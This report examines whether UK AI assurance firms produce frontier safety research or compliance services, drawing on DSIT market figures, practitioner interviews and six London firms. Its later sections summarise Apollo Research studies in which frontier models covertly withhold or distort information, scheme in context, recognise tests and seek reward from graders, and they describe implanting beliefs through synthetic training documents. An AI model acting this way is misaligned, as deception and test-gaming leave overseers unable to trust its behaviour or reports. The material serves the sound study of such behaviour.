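# Whether British AI assurance firms produce frontier safety research or compliance services

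## What AI assurance firms sell and what counts as frontier safety research

The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems, and traces the term to accountancy. Measuring means gathering data on how a system behaves, and evaluating means weighing its risks and effects, often against a standard. Communicating means giving the results to whoever needs them, as a report, a dashboard or perhaps one day a certificate. Assurance firms sell this work on systems they neither built nor run, usually to the organisation whose system they examine.

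The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran British policy on the AI assurance market until 2026. Its report *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) puts the number of specialist firms in the UK at 84. DSIT's functions pass to other departments under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), with AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI) going to the Cabinet Office. AISI tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

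AI assurance covers very different kinds of work. One firm may spend months studying whether the newest models deceive their testers, while another sells software that keeps a register of a bank's AI tools and produces the paperwork for a regulator. Estimating how much of this work is research on severe risks and how much is help with compliance requires a consistent way to classify it.

### The products

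DSIT found two main groups of product: advice, training and procedural tools that help a client set up its own checks, and technical tools for examining the AI system itself. The names that come up most often are these:

- An impact assessment is a forecast, before launch, of how a system will affect people, including their privacy and their rights.
- A technical audit tests a system's inputs and outputs, for accuracy or for bias.
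- A compliance audit reviews whether a team has followed its internal policies or the law. An auditor can do much of this from documents.
- Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm.
- A model evaluation puts a model through set tasks to find out what it can do, or what it tends to do.
- Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, person or organisation has met a set standard.
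- A governance platform is software that lists an organisation's AI systems, scores their risks and produces records for managers or regulators.

DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* gives official definitions for most of these. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) adds two more kinds of audit: inspection by a regulator, which is not for sale, and sociotechnical audit, which examines a system's effects on society.

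Certification is the least developed item on the list. In 2024 DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK. A year later UKAS, the national accreditation body, was running a pilot for organisations that certify clients against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. Accreditation is a check on the certifier. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a June 2026 statement by the trade association techUK, still describes professional certification for assurance practitioners as a future step.

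A single job often combines several products. In 2023, Holistic AI, which sells both audits and a platform, described its audits as having four steps. Its staff document the client's system and assign it a risk level. They test it for one or more of five risks (bias, privacy, efficacy, robustness and explainability), then recommend changes to the system and to the client's documentation and lines of accountability. If they are satisfied with the outcome, they declare that the system conforms to "predetermined standards, practices, or regulations". The same team therefore provides a technical test, some consultancy and something close to a certificate. Many providers told the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a body of four UK regulators, that they offer fixes for the gaps they find, though the client remains responsible for carrying them out, according to DRCF's *Ensuring Trustworthy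 AI*.

### What "third-party" means

Writers on assurance usually distinguish three grades of independence, and British sources disagree about the highest. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls assurance first-party when a company checks its own products and second-party when the assessor has a contract with the organisation it assesses. Assurance is third-party only when no such contract exists, for instance because a government appointed the assessor.

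The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (DSIT, 2025) uses "third-party" more loosely than the Ada Lovelace Institute does. In the roadmap, a third-party provider is any outside firm, and the organisations it assesses are its customers. By the Institute's definition, most of the "third-party assurance" that DSIT wanted to encourage is second-party.

An assessor's contract can determine what the assessor sees and what the public learns. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four "independent evaluators" in November 2026. One of them was Apollo Research, which studies whether frontier models deceive their makers. The terms of Apollo's agreement come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, a second-hand account of a TechCrunch story. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims,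 models and periods. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, and although Apollo can publish its own conclusions, OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them. OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. Under Groves and colleagues' definition, this is second-party work, however independent-minded the six researchers are. Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second-party and third-party work is blurry in practice, and that people call both an "independent audit". "Outside firm" is a safer term, as long as the writer also says who is paying.

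### Three classes, four questions

techUK insists that assurance is "Not a compliance checkbox". Some of it plainly is, and some plainly isn't, so it helps to have classes. Frontier safety research seeks new, reusable knowledge about severe risks from frontier models, or about ways to reduce them. Applied assurance research produces new methods for testing the bias, robustness, privacy or security of AI systems in ordinary use. A compliance service shows that a client meets a law, standard or policy that already exists. This is not a ranking. A careful compliance audit may well protect more people than a weak paper on deceptive models.

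Four questions sort a piece of work:

1. Is its object a frontier model or a deployed product?
2. Does it seek an unknown answer or check a known requirement?
3. Can others use the result?
4. Who ordered it?

The type of system a firm evaluates matters because the risks and the skills differ. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that frontier systems may bring new categories of risk, including deception, autonomous research and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One described the methods for evaluating increasingly autonomous systems as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. This is a single estimate from a study of 15 interviews, but it suggests that a firm good at auditing credit-scoring tools can't simply switch to evaluating frontier models.

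The distinction between an unknown answer and a known requirement has an official precedent. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that later became part of DSIT, separated "compliance assurance", which compares a system with existing standards, from "risk assurance", which asks an open-ended question about how the system works. CDEI considered an independent assessor essential for compliance assurance but optional for risk assurance. It also assigned each technique to one category, placing both bias audits and red-teaming under risk assurance. That is too coarse for this report, since the same technique can serve either purpose.

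Work counts as research rather than skilled private testing if others can use the result. A new test, a data set or a finding about a widely used model adds to public knowledge, whereas a confidential report helps one client. Who commissioned the work is the weakest guide to whether it is research, because a client can commission real research. It is a better guide to how far to trust the result and whether the work would continue if the client lost interest.

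### A hiring tool and a frontier model

New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires an independent bias audit of software that screens job applicants for employers in the city. The law prescribes the measure, the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the software puts forward 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

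The audit examines a deployed product. The auditor doesn't know the figure in advance, but the law specifies which figure to compute, so the audit checks a known requirement. The employer must post a summary of the results, which tells applicants something about one tool but gives other auditors no new method. The employer or its software supplier ordered the audit because the law requires one. The audit is therefore a compliance service, and Holistic AI cites the same law among its reasons for offering audits. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed objected that the metric leaves out a system's overall accuracy, so an employer could comply with the law using a tool that scores well on bias but chooses badly among applicants of every group.

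Work on bias can also be research. DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition, gave over £500,000 to four teams for new ways of auditing AI systems for bias in recruitment and other fields. The competition ended in March 2025, according to the UK government roadmap, and the teams' solutions are now public. The work counts as applied assurance research because the teams had no settled method to apply and other auditors can use the solutions.

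In 2024, Apollo Research tested OpenAI's unreleased o1 for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the model's developers or users did not intend (*About Apollo*). The testers had no rulebook specifying what to look for. That same year, Apollo published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme in context.

A later study by the two organisations illustrates how much they had to invent. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses "covert actions" as a stand-in for scheming and defines them as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers found such behaviour in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of anti-scheming principles before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7%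 to 0.3% in o4-mini. The researchers warn that some of this drop may have occurred because the models became better at recognising tests.

Scheming tests of this sort are frontier safety research because they examine frontier models, address a question nobody has answered, and produce published definitions and figures that others can use or dispute. In both the o1 test and the hiring audit, the organisation under examination gave the examiners access. Knowing who ordered the work would not have distinguished the two cases.

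Work can count as frontier safety research without being good. In July 2025, AISI researchers complained that many scheming evaluations rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* presents this criticism alongside the defence that extreme scenarios reveal what a model is capable of. If the critics are right, some of this work is poor research, but it is still research. Critics could hardly make the same complaint about a hiring audit, because the law sets the question it has to answer.

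The boundary between safety research and compliance services may also move. According to ITPro, OpenAI says its November 2026 agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. If assessors agree on what a scheming test must contain, and developers have to report the result to someone, the test will become a compliance audit of a frontier model. That looks some way off because the methods are still in dispute.

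### A company chatbot

Red-teaming a company chatbot is harder to classify. Suppose a bank builds a customer-service chatbot on a frontier model and hires an outside firm to try to break it. The firm is testing a product that runs on a frontier model. The search for failures is open-ended, so CDEI would call it risk assurance, but the bank ordered the work and will probably keep the report private.

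The classification should depend on what the testers do. If they run a library of known attacks and compare the replies with the bank's policy on what the chatbot may say, they are providing a compliance service. If they devise a new kind of attack and publish the method so that other people can test other chatbots with it, that part of the job is applied assurance research. If the attack also gets the underlying model to help with a biological weapon, a published account of it is frontier safety research, even though a bank paid for the work.

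A private attempt to break the chatbot with familiar tools, without testing it against a particular policy, is a security service and fits none of the three classes. A fair amount of commercial testing may be like this. It would be too generous to the firms to count such work as research because it is technical, but unfair to count it as compliance.

When it is unclear whether work counts as frontier safety research, the assessor's access gives a rough clue. The UK government roadmap describes a range from "white box" access to a system's inner workings down to access to relevant documents. A firm that has seen only documents can't have discovered much about how a model behaves.

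### The six firms

This report uses six firms with a base or office in London as test cases. They were chosen to cover the range of the industry, from research on frontier models to software for compliance teams, so they are not a representative sample and cannot show what a typical firm does.

Apollo Research studies scheming, evaluates frontier models for the companies that build them and advises governments. It also offers Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents. Since 2026 it has been a public benefit corporation (a US form of for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Conjecture, a start-up, set out in 2022 to research how to keep advanced AI under control. Faculty mainly builds AI systems for businesses and public bodies, but also does safety work on models. Holistic AI sells audits and a governance platform to companies that use AI. Advai tests how and when AI systems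 fail, and defence is one of its markets. Mindgard, a spin-out from Lancaster University, sells automated red-teaming to organisations worried about the security of their AI.

Apollo is hard to classify as an assurance firm. DSIT excluded not-for-profit and research organisations from its 2024 count of the market, reasoning that they do not provide commercial services. Apollo was then working under a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that gives a project its legal home, so DSIT's rule would probably have excluded it. The case for including it has grown stronger since. Apollo examines systems that other companies built, reports evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025, and now has a corporate form and a product. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece, names Apollo and Faculty as firms in the British assurance ecosystem,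 though only in passing.

If Apollo is included, at least one of the six firms has frontier safety research at the centre of its business. Without Apollo, the case that British assurance firms do frontier research depends on Faculty's safety work and on Conjecture, which only loosely fits the description of an assurance firm because it was founded to do its own research rather than to examine other people's systems. Any total for the six should therefore be given both with and without Apollo.

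## What market surveys and interviews show about the work

The main official source on the British assurance industry as a whole is the market study that DSIT published in November 2024. Its economic figures come from the consultancy Frontier Economics, which published its own summary, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. Another contractor, DG Cities, surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries for the study and interviewed 30 senior people in self-driving vehicles, finance and recruitment. DSIT wanted to know how big the market was and what would make it grow. The study was not designed to separate research from compliance work, but several of its figures are relevant to that distinction.

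### Who the 524 suppliers are

DSIT estimates that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK:

- 84 specialised assurance companies, which sell assurance as part of their core offering
- 225 AI developers, which build AI systems and also supply assurance
- 182 diversified firms, which sell assurance alongside other things
- 33 in-house adopters, which use AI and do assurance work of their own

DSIT defines only the "specialised" group; the descriptions of the other groups are inferred from their names. Together the firms employ an estimated 12,572 people. Between 47% and 69% of suppliers are in London, with smaller clusters in the South East, Scotland and the North West. techUK (2024) names its members Advai and Holistic AI as being among the 524 firms.

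Only 16% of the suppliers are specialists, and the largest group is AI developers. DSIT's explanation is that developers can see how their own models were made, while outside firms often can't get the access they need. Some of what DSIT counts as the assurance market may therefore be developers checking their own AI rather than work by assurance firms.

The workforce is even more lopsided, with specialists and AI developers employing 96% of it. That leaves about 500 people for the 215 diversified firms and in-house adopters, an average of two to three each. This is very few if the diversified group includes the big accountancy and consulting firms. It may not include them, or their assurance staff may be hard to identify from outside. DSIT does not say how the 96% divides between specialists and developers, so the study does not show how many people work for specialist assurance firms.

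### How old the count is, and how firms got into it

DSIT published the full economic assessment as an annex. The main report gives the results but not how Frontier Economics found the firms or estimated their revenue.

The "2024" figures probably describe the market in the winter of 2023–24. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists a £159,725 award to Frontier Economics for work under the AI Assurance Programme from 29 November 2023 to 22 March 2024. The notice does not name the study behind the figures, but the dates fit, since Imperial College London cites the finished study as a May 2024 document.

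Studies of neighbouring markets suggest how such counts usually work. The Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market* used software to search the websites of more than two million UK businesses, along with news, social media and company filings, for chosen keywords, and found 890 firms. DSIT later commissioned Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, which combines machine-learning analysis of websites with a classification scheme. Perspective Economics calls this method experimental.

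Frontier Economics probably worked in a similar way, though this is not certain. If so, it counted firms based on the words they use to describe themselves, which would favour companies that advertise "AI assurance" over groups that call the same activity evaluations or alignment research. The total would also depend on the choice of keywords.

DSIT's conclusion that the number of specialist assurance firms has grown significantly in two years relies on figures from two different kinds of study. The government's 2023 study counted 17 specialists in a survey of the whole AI industry, while DSIT counted 84 in a study that looked specifically for assurance firms. A more careful search will find more firms even if nobody has founded any. Some of the growth is surely real, since the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* shows the total number of AI companies rising from 3,170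 in 2022 to 5,862 in 2024. But that total less than doubled, while the count of assurance specialists rose nearly fivefold.

DSIT's count of assurance firms seems to be the latest official one. In June 2026, techUK was still using the 2024 figures for the market's value and workforce.

### What £1.01 billion measures

DSIT's headline figure for the market, £1.01 billion, is gross value added (GVA), which is smaller than revenue. GVA is the value of what a firm produces minus the cost of the goods and services it buys to produce it, which is roughly the firm's wage bill plus its profit. For example, an audit firm that invoices £1 million in a year and spends £400,000 on cloud computing, software and subcontractors has a GVA of £600,000. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study* reports the same ratio for large AI companies, 60p of GVA for every £1 of revenue, and a much lower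 ratio for small and medium-sized firms.

GVA is a poor guide to research, though it is a reasonable measure of an industry's weight in the economy. An estimate that starts from sales counts a compliance audit in full, but it records little or nothing for a free paper funded by donors or investors, however useful the paper is.

The 84 specialists contribute £0.36 billion in GVA, or 36% of the total, which averages about £4.3 million each. At the market-wide average of about £80,000 in GVA per employee, a specialist would need more than 50 staff to produce that much. Yet DSIT describes the specialists as predominantly small and medium-sized firms and microbusinesses (usually defined as having fewer than ten staff). A few larger companies therefore probably account for most of the money. If so, the mix of research and compliance among the specialists depends heavily on what those companies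 sell, and DSIT does not name them.

### Where 161 firms and £18.8 billion come from

The UK government's 2025 roadmap adds to the confusion by giving two different figures. The minister writes in the foreword that the market has "over 524 companies", while the introduction attributes "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms" to the same 2024 study. The figure of 161 does not appear in the study's main text, and the roadmap does not explain it.

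No combination of the four groups adds up to 161, so the figure must cut across them. The most likely reading is that it leaves out foreign companies that sell assurance in Britain, which would then make up more than two-thirds of the 524. It could also count only independent providers, since techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* notes that the roadmap covers outside firms and not companies' internal checks. Both readings are guesses, but under either one, 161 doesn't mean that the market shrank between 2024 and 2025.

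The two forecasts for 2035 differ because they rest on different assumptions. Frontier Economics forecasts £6.53 billion of GVA, assuming that the market keeps growing as it did over the previous five years, even if many of the present barriers persist. That is growth of about 18% or 19% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024. The government's roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed", which requires growth of about 30% a year.

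Frontier Economics meant its £6.53 billion figure as the size the market might reach with many of the barriers still in place. In his foreword to the 2024 study, however, the Secretary of State wrote that the market could pass that figure "if action is taken", and techUK likewise made it depend on removing market barriers.

Neither forecast has much to do with frontier research. DSIT calls assurance a "derivative product" because demand for it grows as more organisations use AI, and the higher forecast depends largely on wider adoption. Most of the new adopters would be banks, hospitals and recruiters, which mainly need evidence from assurance firms that a particular tool works and is lawful. The market could therefore reach £18.8 billion with hardly any more research on severe risks than there is now.

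### No category for research

DSIT sorts products into two groups, procedural help and technical tools. Neither has a subdivision for research, and the scheme does not separate work on frontier models from work on ordinary products. A firm that tests the newest models for dangerous capabilities and a firm that tests a bank's credit-scoring system would both count as suppliers of technical tools.

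The best available hint about the balance between the two groups is secondhand. DSIT cites interviews by the UK's digital regulators in which larger providers tended to offer audits of a system's whole life, with tailored recommendations, while smaller ones tended to offer "hands-off governance audits". Most specialists are small, so if this pattern holds for them, many of the 84 sell reviews of a client's processes and seldom run a model themselves. This inference is weak because it rests on one remark about tendencies, and Apollo and Mindgard are small firms that do highly technical work.

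The study's count of 524 firms is skewed further because it excludes non-profits and research organisations, which DSIT accepts play an important part in assurance. These organisations are the most likely to produce research, so the count is not evidence that British assurance produces little of it.

If the 225 companies include frontier model developers with British offices, however, the £1.01 billion could cover some frontier safety research that those developers do on their own models.

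The study presents research as something the government would like more of. DSIT promised to work with AISI on assurance research, and Frontier Economics lists support for research and development among five areas for policy. The consultancy also names "positive externalities" as one of four barriers in the market. These are benefits to people who are not party to a sale and don't pay for them. For example, once a firm publishes a new test for deceptive behaviour, rivals can use it too, so the firm bears the whole cost and collects only part of the benefit. Economists expect markets to supply too little of such goods. Frontier Economics does not apply this argument to safety research in its summary, but the argument fits safety research at least as well as anything else.

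A year later the government complained in its roadmap that Britain had few forums for collaborative research and development on assurance. This is some evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't measure how much research firms do.

### What buyers know about

The survey is more informative about customers. Among the business leaders DG Cities questioned, familiarity with different kinds of assurance varied a great deal:

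| Technique | Familiar with it |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 98% |
| Performance testing | 94% |
| Compliance audit | 94% |
| Bias audit | 62% |
| Conformity assessment | 61% |
| Model cards (short public descriptions of a model) | 37% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |

Almost all respondents knew what a compliance audit was, but only about a third had heard of red-teaming. Performance testing, which is technical, was as familiar as compliance audits. The least familiar techniques have newer names, and some respondents may pay a security firm to attack their systems without calling it red-teaming. The survey also measured only whether people recognised a technique, so it doesn't show whether they buy it.

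Customers' reasons for buying assurance point more clearly towards ordinary commercial work. According to DSIT, most users want assurance to protect their reputation. The specialists' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where such checks are already routine. Only 44% of the business leaders felt comfortable showing that their AI complied with existing UK rules, which suggests that there is still a large market for compliance help. British users were also increasingly looking to foreign law, such as the EU AI Act, when seeking assurance.

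None of this would lead a company to order a study of scheming. But a survey of business leaders is also poorly suited to finding the customers who would, because only a handful of companies build frontier models. If one of them spent a large sum on outside evaluations, percentages based on 1,347 people would not visibly change.

### The government's collection of examples

DSIT's other source on the work itself is its Portfolio of AI assurance techniques, which techUK helped to launch and where organisations describe how they have used a technique. In one entry, which Groves and colleagues cite, the auditing firm BABL AI describes third-party audits of automated hiring tools. Like the New York audits, these audits are a compliance service if they follow a prescribed measure.

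Examples like this are useful for learning what a product involves, but much less useful for measuring how common it is. Organisations choose what to submit, and a firm has reason to write up a method that will attract clients but little reason to describe a routine review of a client's policies or a project whose findings the client wants to keep secret. Each entry also counts once, however many times the firm has done the job. Even a complete count of the Portfolio's entries by type would therefore overstate novel techniques and miss repeat business, so it could not show what share of firms' work is research.

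### What practitioners think assurance is for

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners and experts about turning AI assurance into a profession. Four listed their expertise as AI or algorithm auditing, four as general AI assurance, and two as model evaluation. The rest worked on standards, certification or privacy, or chose not to disclose their field.

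Respondents broadly agreed that the work was meant to help establish whether AI systems and the organisations that make them deserve trust, and to check claims about how the systems perform. That description is closer to auditing than to research, because it starts with somebody's claim. But checking a claim can require research. For example, there is no settled way to test a developer's claim that a model cannot help an amateur build a weapon.

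The interviewees did not agree on what the work consisted of. Their answers differed so much that Groves and colleagues could find no coherent set of activities that makes up AI assurance. Many described evaluation as a normal part of the job but meant different things by it. Several with a background in fields like finance wanted to reserve "audit" for a precise procedure with known standards and consequences, while others were happy to use it loosely because clients understand it. The label on a firm's website is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do.

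Assurance work varies greatly with the type of system being tested. Practitioners have fairly well-established methods of checking older predictive models, such as those that score loan applications, for known problems like bias. Methods for generative AI have not kept up with the systems. The same prompt can produce different answers, and a small change in spelling can alter the output noticeably, so testers have to design sets of prompts, vary them, and decide how much variation is acceptable. An ordinary commercial job on a chatbot can therefore involve some invention, which makes it harder to separate applied research from client service, though most of what is invented probably stays with the firm and its client.

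Frontier models also differ in when their risks can arise. One interviewee who evaluates models said that developers have good reasons to treat safety as something to sort out before they release a product. But the capabilities that worried this person most, those with consequences for national security or worse, may become dangerous while a developer is still using the model internally. At that stage there is no product to certify and perhaps no buyer to reassure.

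### How standards narrow the work

The interviewees agreed most strongly on the need for consensus standards. With a standard, an auditor knows what to look for, a client knows what to provide, and a regulator can compare systems assessed by different firms. Some interviewees thought standards also protect an auditor's independence, because a finding based on external criteria is harder to dismiss as one firm's opinion.

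Interviewees criticised the existing standards, mainly the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. They found it too vague to apply consistently, so two assurance firms in finance might interpret it differently. They also complained that many of its criteria are binary and cover only whether a process exists, not how good it is. One auditor said of certain criteria, "I could comply by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount." An organisation with a thin impact assessment passes, as does one with a thorough assessment.

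Interviewees disagreed about whether to adopt an imperfect standard now. Some favoured doing so to give the field momentum, while others feared that even a short period under a poor standard would turn assurance into symbolic compliance. As a compromise, one auditor suggested templates for common uses such as hiring or content moderation, where people already understand the main concerns. Firms could then adapt the templates to related systems.

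Once researchers have found a good method, a standard can move the work from research into compliance without harm, because the method then becomes cheaper and more people can use it. But a standard that fixes the method too early can do harm. The UK government worried about this when it considered certifying assurance firms' processes. It held back partly because certification might imply a consensus on good practice that doesn't exist, and because firms would find it harder to update a certified process. It also noted that a comparable scheme for security products usually takes six months to a year, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

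Because standards are immature, much current assurance work involves professional judgement, with no agreed answer for an inspector to check it against. But immature standards do not show that firms are doing research, since a firm can sell a compliance service against a vague standard. Several interviewees thought this was already happening.

### What makes clients pay

Interviewees expected regulation and market pressure to be the main forces shaping the industry. Two thought the market was more developed in heavily regulated sectors, and one of them said auditors were finding plenty of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing. Two thought companies had too little reason to buy assurance without regulation and legal liability. One auditor wanted annual audits to be compulsory from 2027, with the years before then used to build up the industry.

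Most interviewees doubted that governments would require assurance, since policy was moving towards deregulation at the time. They put more hope in commercial motives, because a large company may want reassurance about its legal risk before it adopts a system, or may fear exclusion from the European market. One interviewee described a multinational consulting firm that asked a supplier to get certified, after which the supplier could also do business with the firm's competitors. By 2026 techUK was reporting that investors asked for assurance evidence, insurers considered it when deciding on cover, and procurement teams were starting to write AI governance into contracts.

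These are reasons to buy a dependable answer about a particular system. A company worried about liability has no obvious reason to pay for a general finding that its rivals can read. However, many interviewees said they wanted, for moral reasons, to do good through their work, and such people might do research that no client has ordered. Groves and colleagues judged that personal motives had less influence than regulation or the market, and warned that commercial pressure can weaken them.

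Regulation also affects which firms get the work. One interviewee argued that the audit rules in the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, were so demanding that only very large firms could meet them, and that the four biggest accountancy networks had largely taken over the market as a result. More compulsory auditing would not necessarily help the small technical firms that do research.

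The sources seem to disagree on whether supply or demand is lagging. The people interviewed for the 2024 economic analysis thought supply lagged behind possible demand, and DSIT put the gap between current turnover and possible spending at between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. Groves and colleagues cite the digital regulators as finding that demand for third-party assurance lags behind supply. The findings differ mostly because the first concerns possible demand. Many organisations could use assurance and might pay for it if they understood it better, but firms earn no revenue from them until they buy it.

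*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) describes limits on both supply and demand in defence, where Advai does some of its business. techUK's summary of the study lists obstacles including a shortage of long-term funding for suppliers and, among buyers, slow procurement and confusion about what is on offer. Without long-term funding, a firm will struggle to keep people on research that may take years to pay off.

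### What fifteen interviews can show about Britain

The interviews include reasons and disagreements that a market count cannot capture, but they can't be used to estimate percentages. If two out of 15 people hold a view, we know that some practitioners hold it, but not how many. Groves and colleagues call their evidence partial and note that the interviewees came from organisations with different and possibly conflicting interests. Those interests sometimes showed in the interviews, where several people recommended their own organisations to set standards or certify practitioners.

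The study was also international, and the researchers do not separate British answers from the others. The named participants include people from METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, and Eticas AI, a Spanish auditing company. None of them comes from Apollo, Conjecture, Faculty, Holistic AI, Advai or Mindgard, although some participants chose to remain anonymous.

Some of the findings should still apply to Britain, because ISO/IEC 42001 is the same there as in the United States and generative models are just as hard to test. The findings on demand apply less well. Britain has no general AI law, so British firms get compliance business from foreign rules, sector regulators and clients' own policies. Measuring how much business each source brings would require contracts and accounts.

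### The 2026 consortium

The government's main response so far has been to organise the profession. It considered three ways to raise quality, and preferred certifying or registering individuals to certifying firms' processes or accrediting the firms. The AI Assurance Consortium began work in June 2026 with DSIT's support. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs the consortium, and techUK leads its industry advisory group.

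In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics for practitioners, describe the skills that different assurance roles require (firms report shortages), and map the information that assurance providers need from clients. All three are meant as foundations for a certification scheme, which will probably start with AI auditing because techUK and the government regard it as the most mature part of the market.

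None of these tasks is research on AI systems, though the third could help researchers if it leads clients to grant better access. The official programme handles research separately. The National Physical Laboratory (the UK's measurement institute) and AISI lead on innovation and measurement, and an £11 million fund supports new methods for high-capability AI.

Starting with auditing makes sense because a certificate needs an agreed body of knowledge, and for work on frontier models that knowledge is still changing quickly. One person Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted a certificate general enough to survive fast changes in the field but precise enough to be meaningful. Groves and colleagues think this problem is most acute for frontier systems. Another interviewee doubted that experienced practitioners would want one more certificate.

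## What the firms have published

Published papers are the easiest part of the firms' work to check, because a reader can see what the researchers tested and whether anyone else can use the result. To compare the firms fairly, this report counts any paper that appeared on the preprint server arXiv, or in conference or workshop proceedings, between January 2023 and November 2026, if at least one author was on the firm's staff and listed the firm as an affiliation. It excludes blog posts, product announcements and chapters in other organisations' reports.

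| Firm | Papers | Frontier safety research | Applied assurance research | Compliance | State of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | Minimum |
| Mindgard | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Minimum |
| Conjecture | None found | – | – | – | Incomplete: one search |
| Faculty | Not counted | – | – | – | One search, no result |
| Holistic AI | Not counted | – | – | – | Incomplete: no paper located |
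| Advai | Not counted | – | – | – | No search |

The search was far more thorough for Apollo than for the other five firms, so the table can't be used to rank them. The six firms have published at least ten papers, nine of them frontier safety research. All nine are Apollo's, and the only paper counted for the other five firms is applied research. That count is nearly useless as an estimate of their output, because three of them have no count at all.

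The zeros in the compliance column are little evidence of how much compliance work the firms do, because a compliance job ends in a report to a client that rarely contains anything new enough to publish. A count of papers can therefore show that a firm does research, but not what share of its work is research.

### Apollo's experiments on scheming

Six of Apollo Research's nine papers appear in the *Scheming research* list on its website, and the other three are about policy. The earliest of the six, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming* (December 2024), reports that several of the six frontier models Apollo tested could scheme when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. "In context" means that the model picks up its goal, and the fact that the goal conflicts with what other people want, from the material it is given rather than from its training. The result is good evidence that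 these models had the ability, but because of the nudge it is weak evidence of how often they would use it in ordinary work.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Apollo and OpenAI tested whether training can stop models from scheming. They looked for early signs of scheming in controlled situations unlike normal use. Covert actions by o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% in the study.

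Apollo Research acknowledges that the models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the results, because a model that has learned when it is being checked will produce the same low rate of deception as one that has stopped deceiving people. In a later paper, several of the same researchers reported that the training generalised significantly worse when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

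The later paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), tries to get round the problem. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The model may learn to do what its designers wanted, or it may learn to score well with the grader, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell the two apart by watching the model.

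Their idea is to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Simply stating the grader's preference in the prompt works badly, because capable models may treat the statement as a test. GPT-5.5 did this in one example, and handed in code in the users' preferred style. So the researchers implanted the belief through training instead:

1. They invented a world in which, say, OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite.
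2. A language model wrote thousands of documents set in that world, including memos, news articles and academic papers.
3. They trained one copy of the model on those documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the code.

The documents describe what each party rewards but never show an AI system acting on that information, so the model can't just imitate them.

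The swap matters because an earlier version of the experiment, in which the documents gave only one party's preference, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law favoured a certain style, the model inferred that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. The change in behaviour therefore didn't show whom the model was trying to please. Giving two parties opposing preferences removes that ambiguity.

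Write *f* for a coding style, *G* for the grader and *D* for the other party. The measure is then

gap = R(G prefers *f*, D prefers the alternative) − R(G prefers the alternative, D prefers *f*)

where R is the share of programs that use *f*. If the first copy uses *f* in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. For most results the researchers convert each rate to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), before subtracting. A style that already appears in 98% of programs has almost no room to rise, and a plain subtraction would hide a strong preference.

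They first tested the method on cases where they knew the answer, training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most comparisons, but the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this mainly to weak training of that version. They may be right, since its gaps did move towards the user compared with the original model, but a method biased towards the grader would also produce this pattern.

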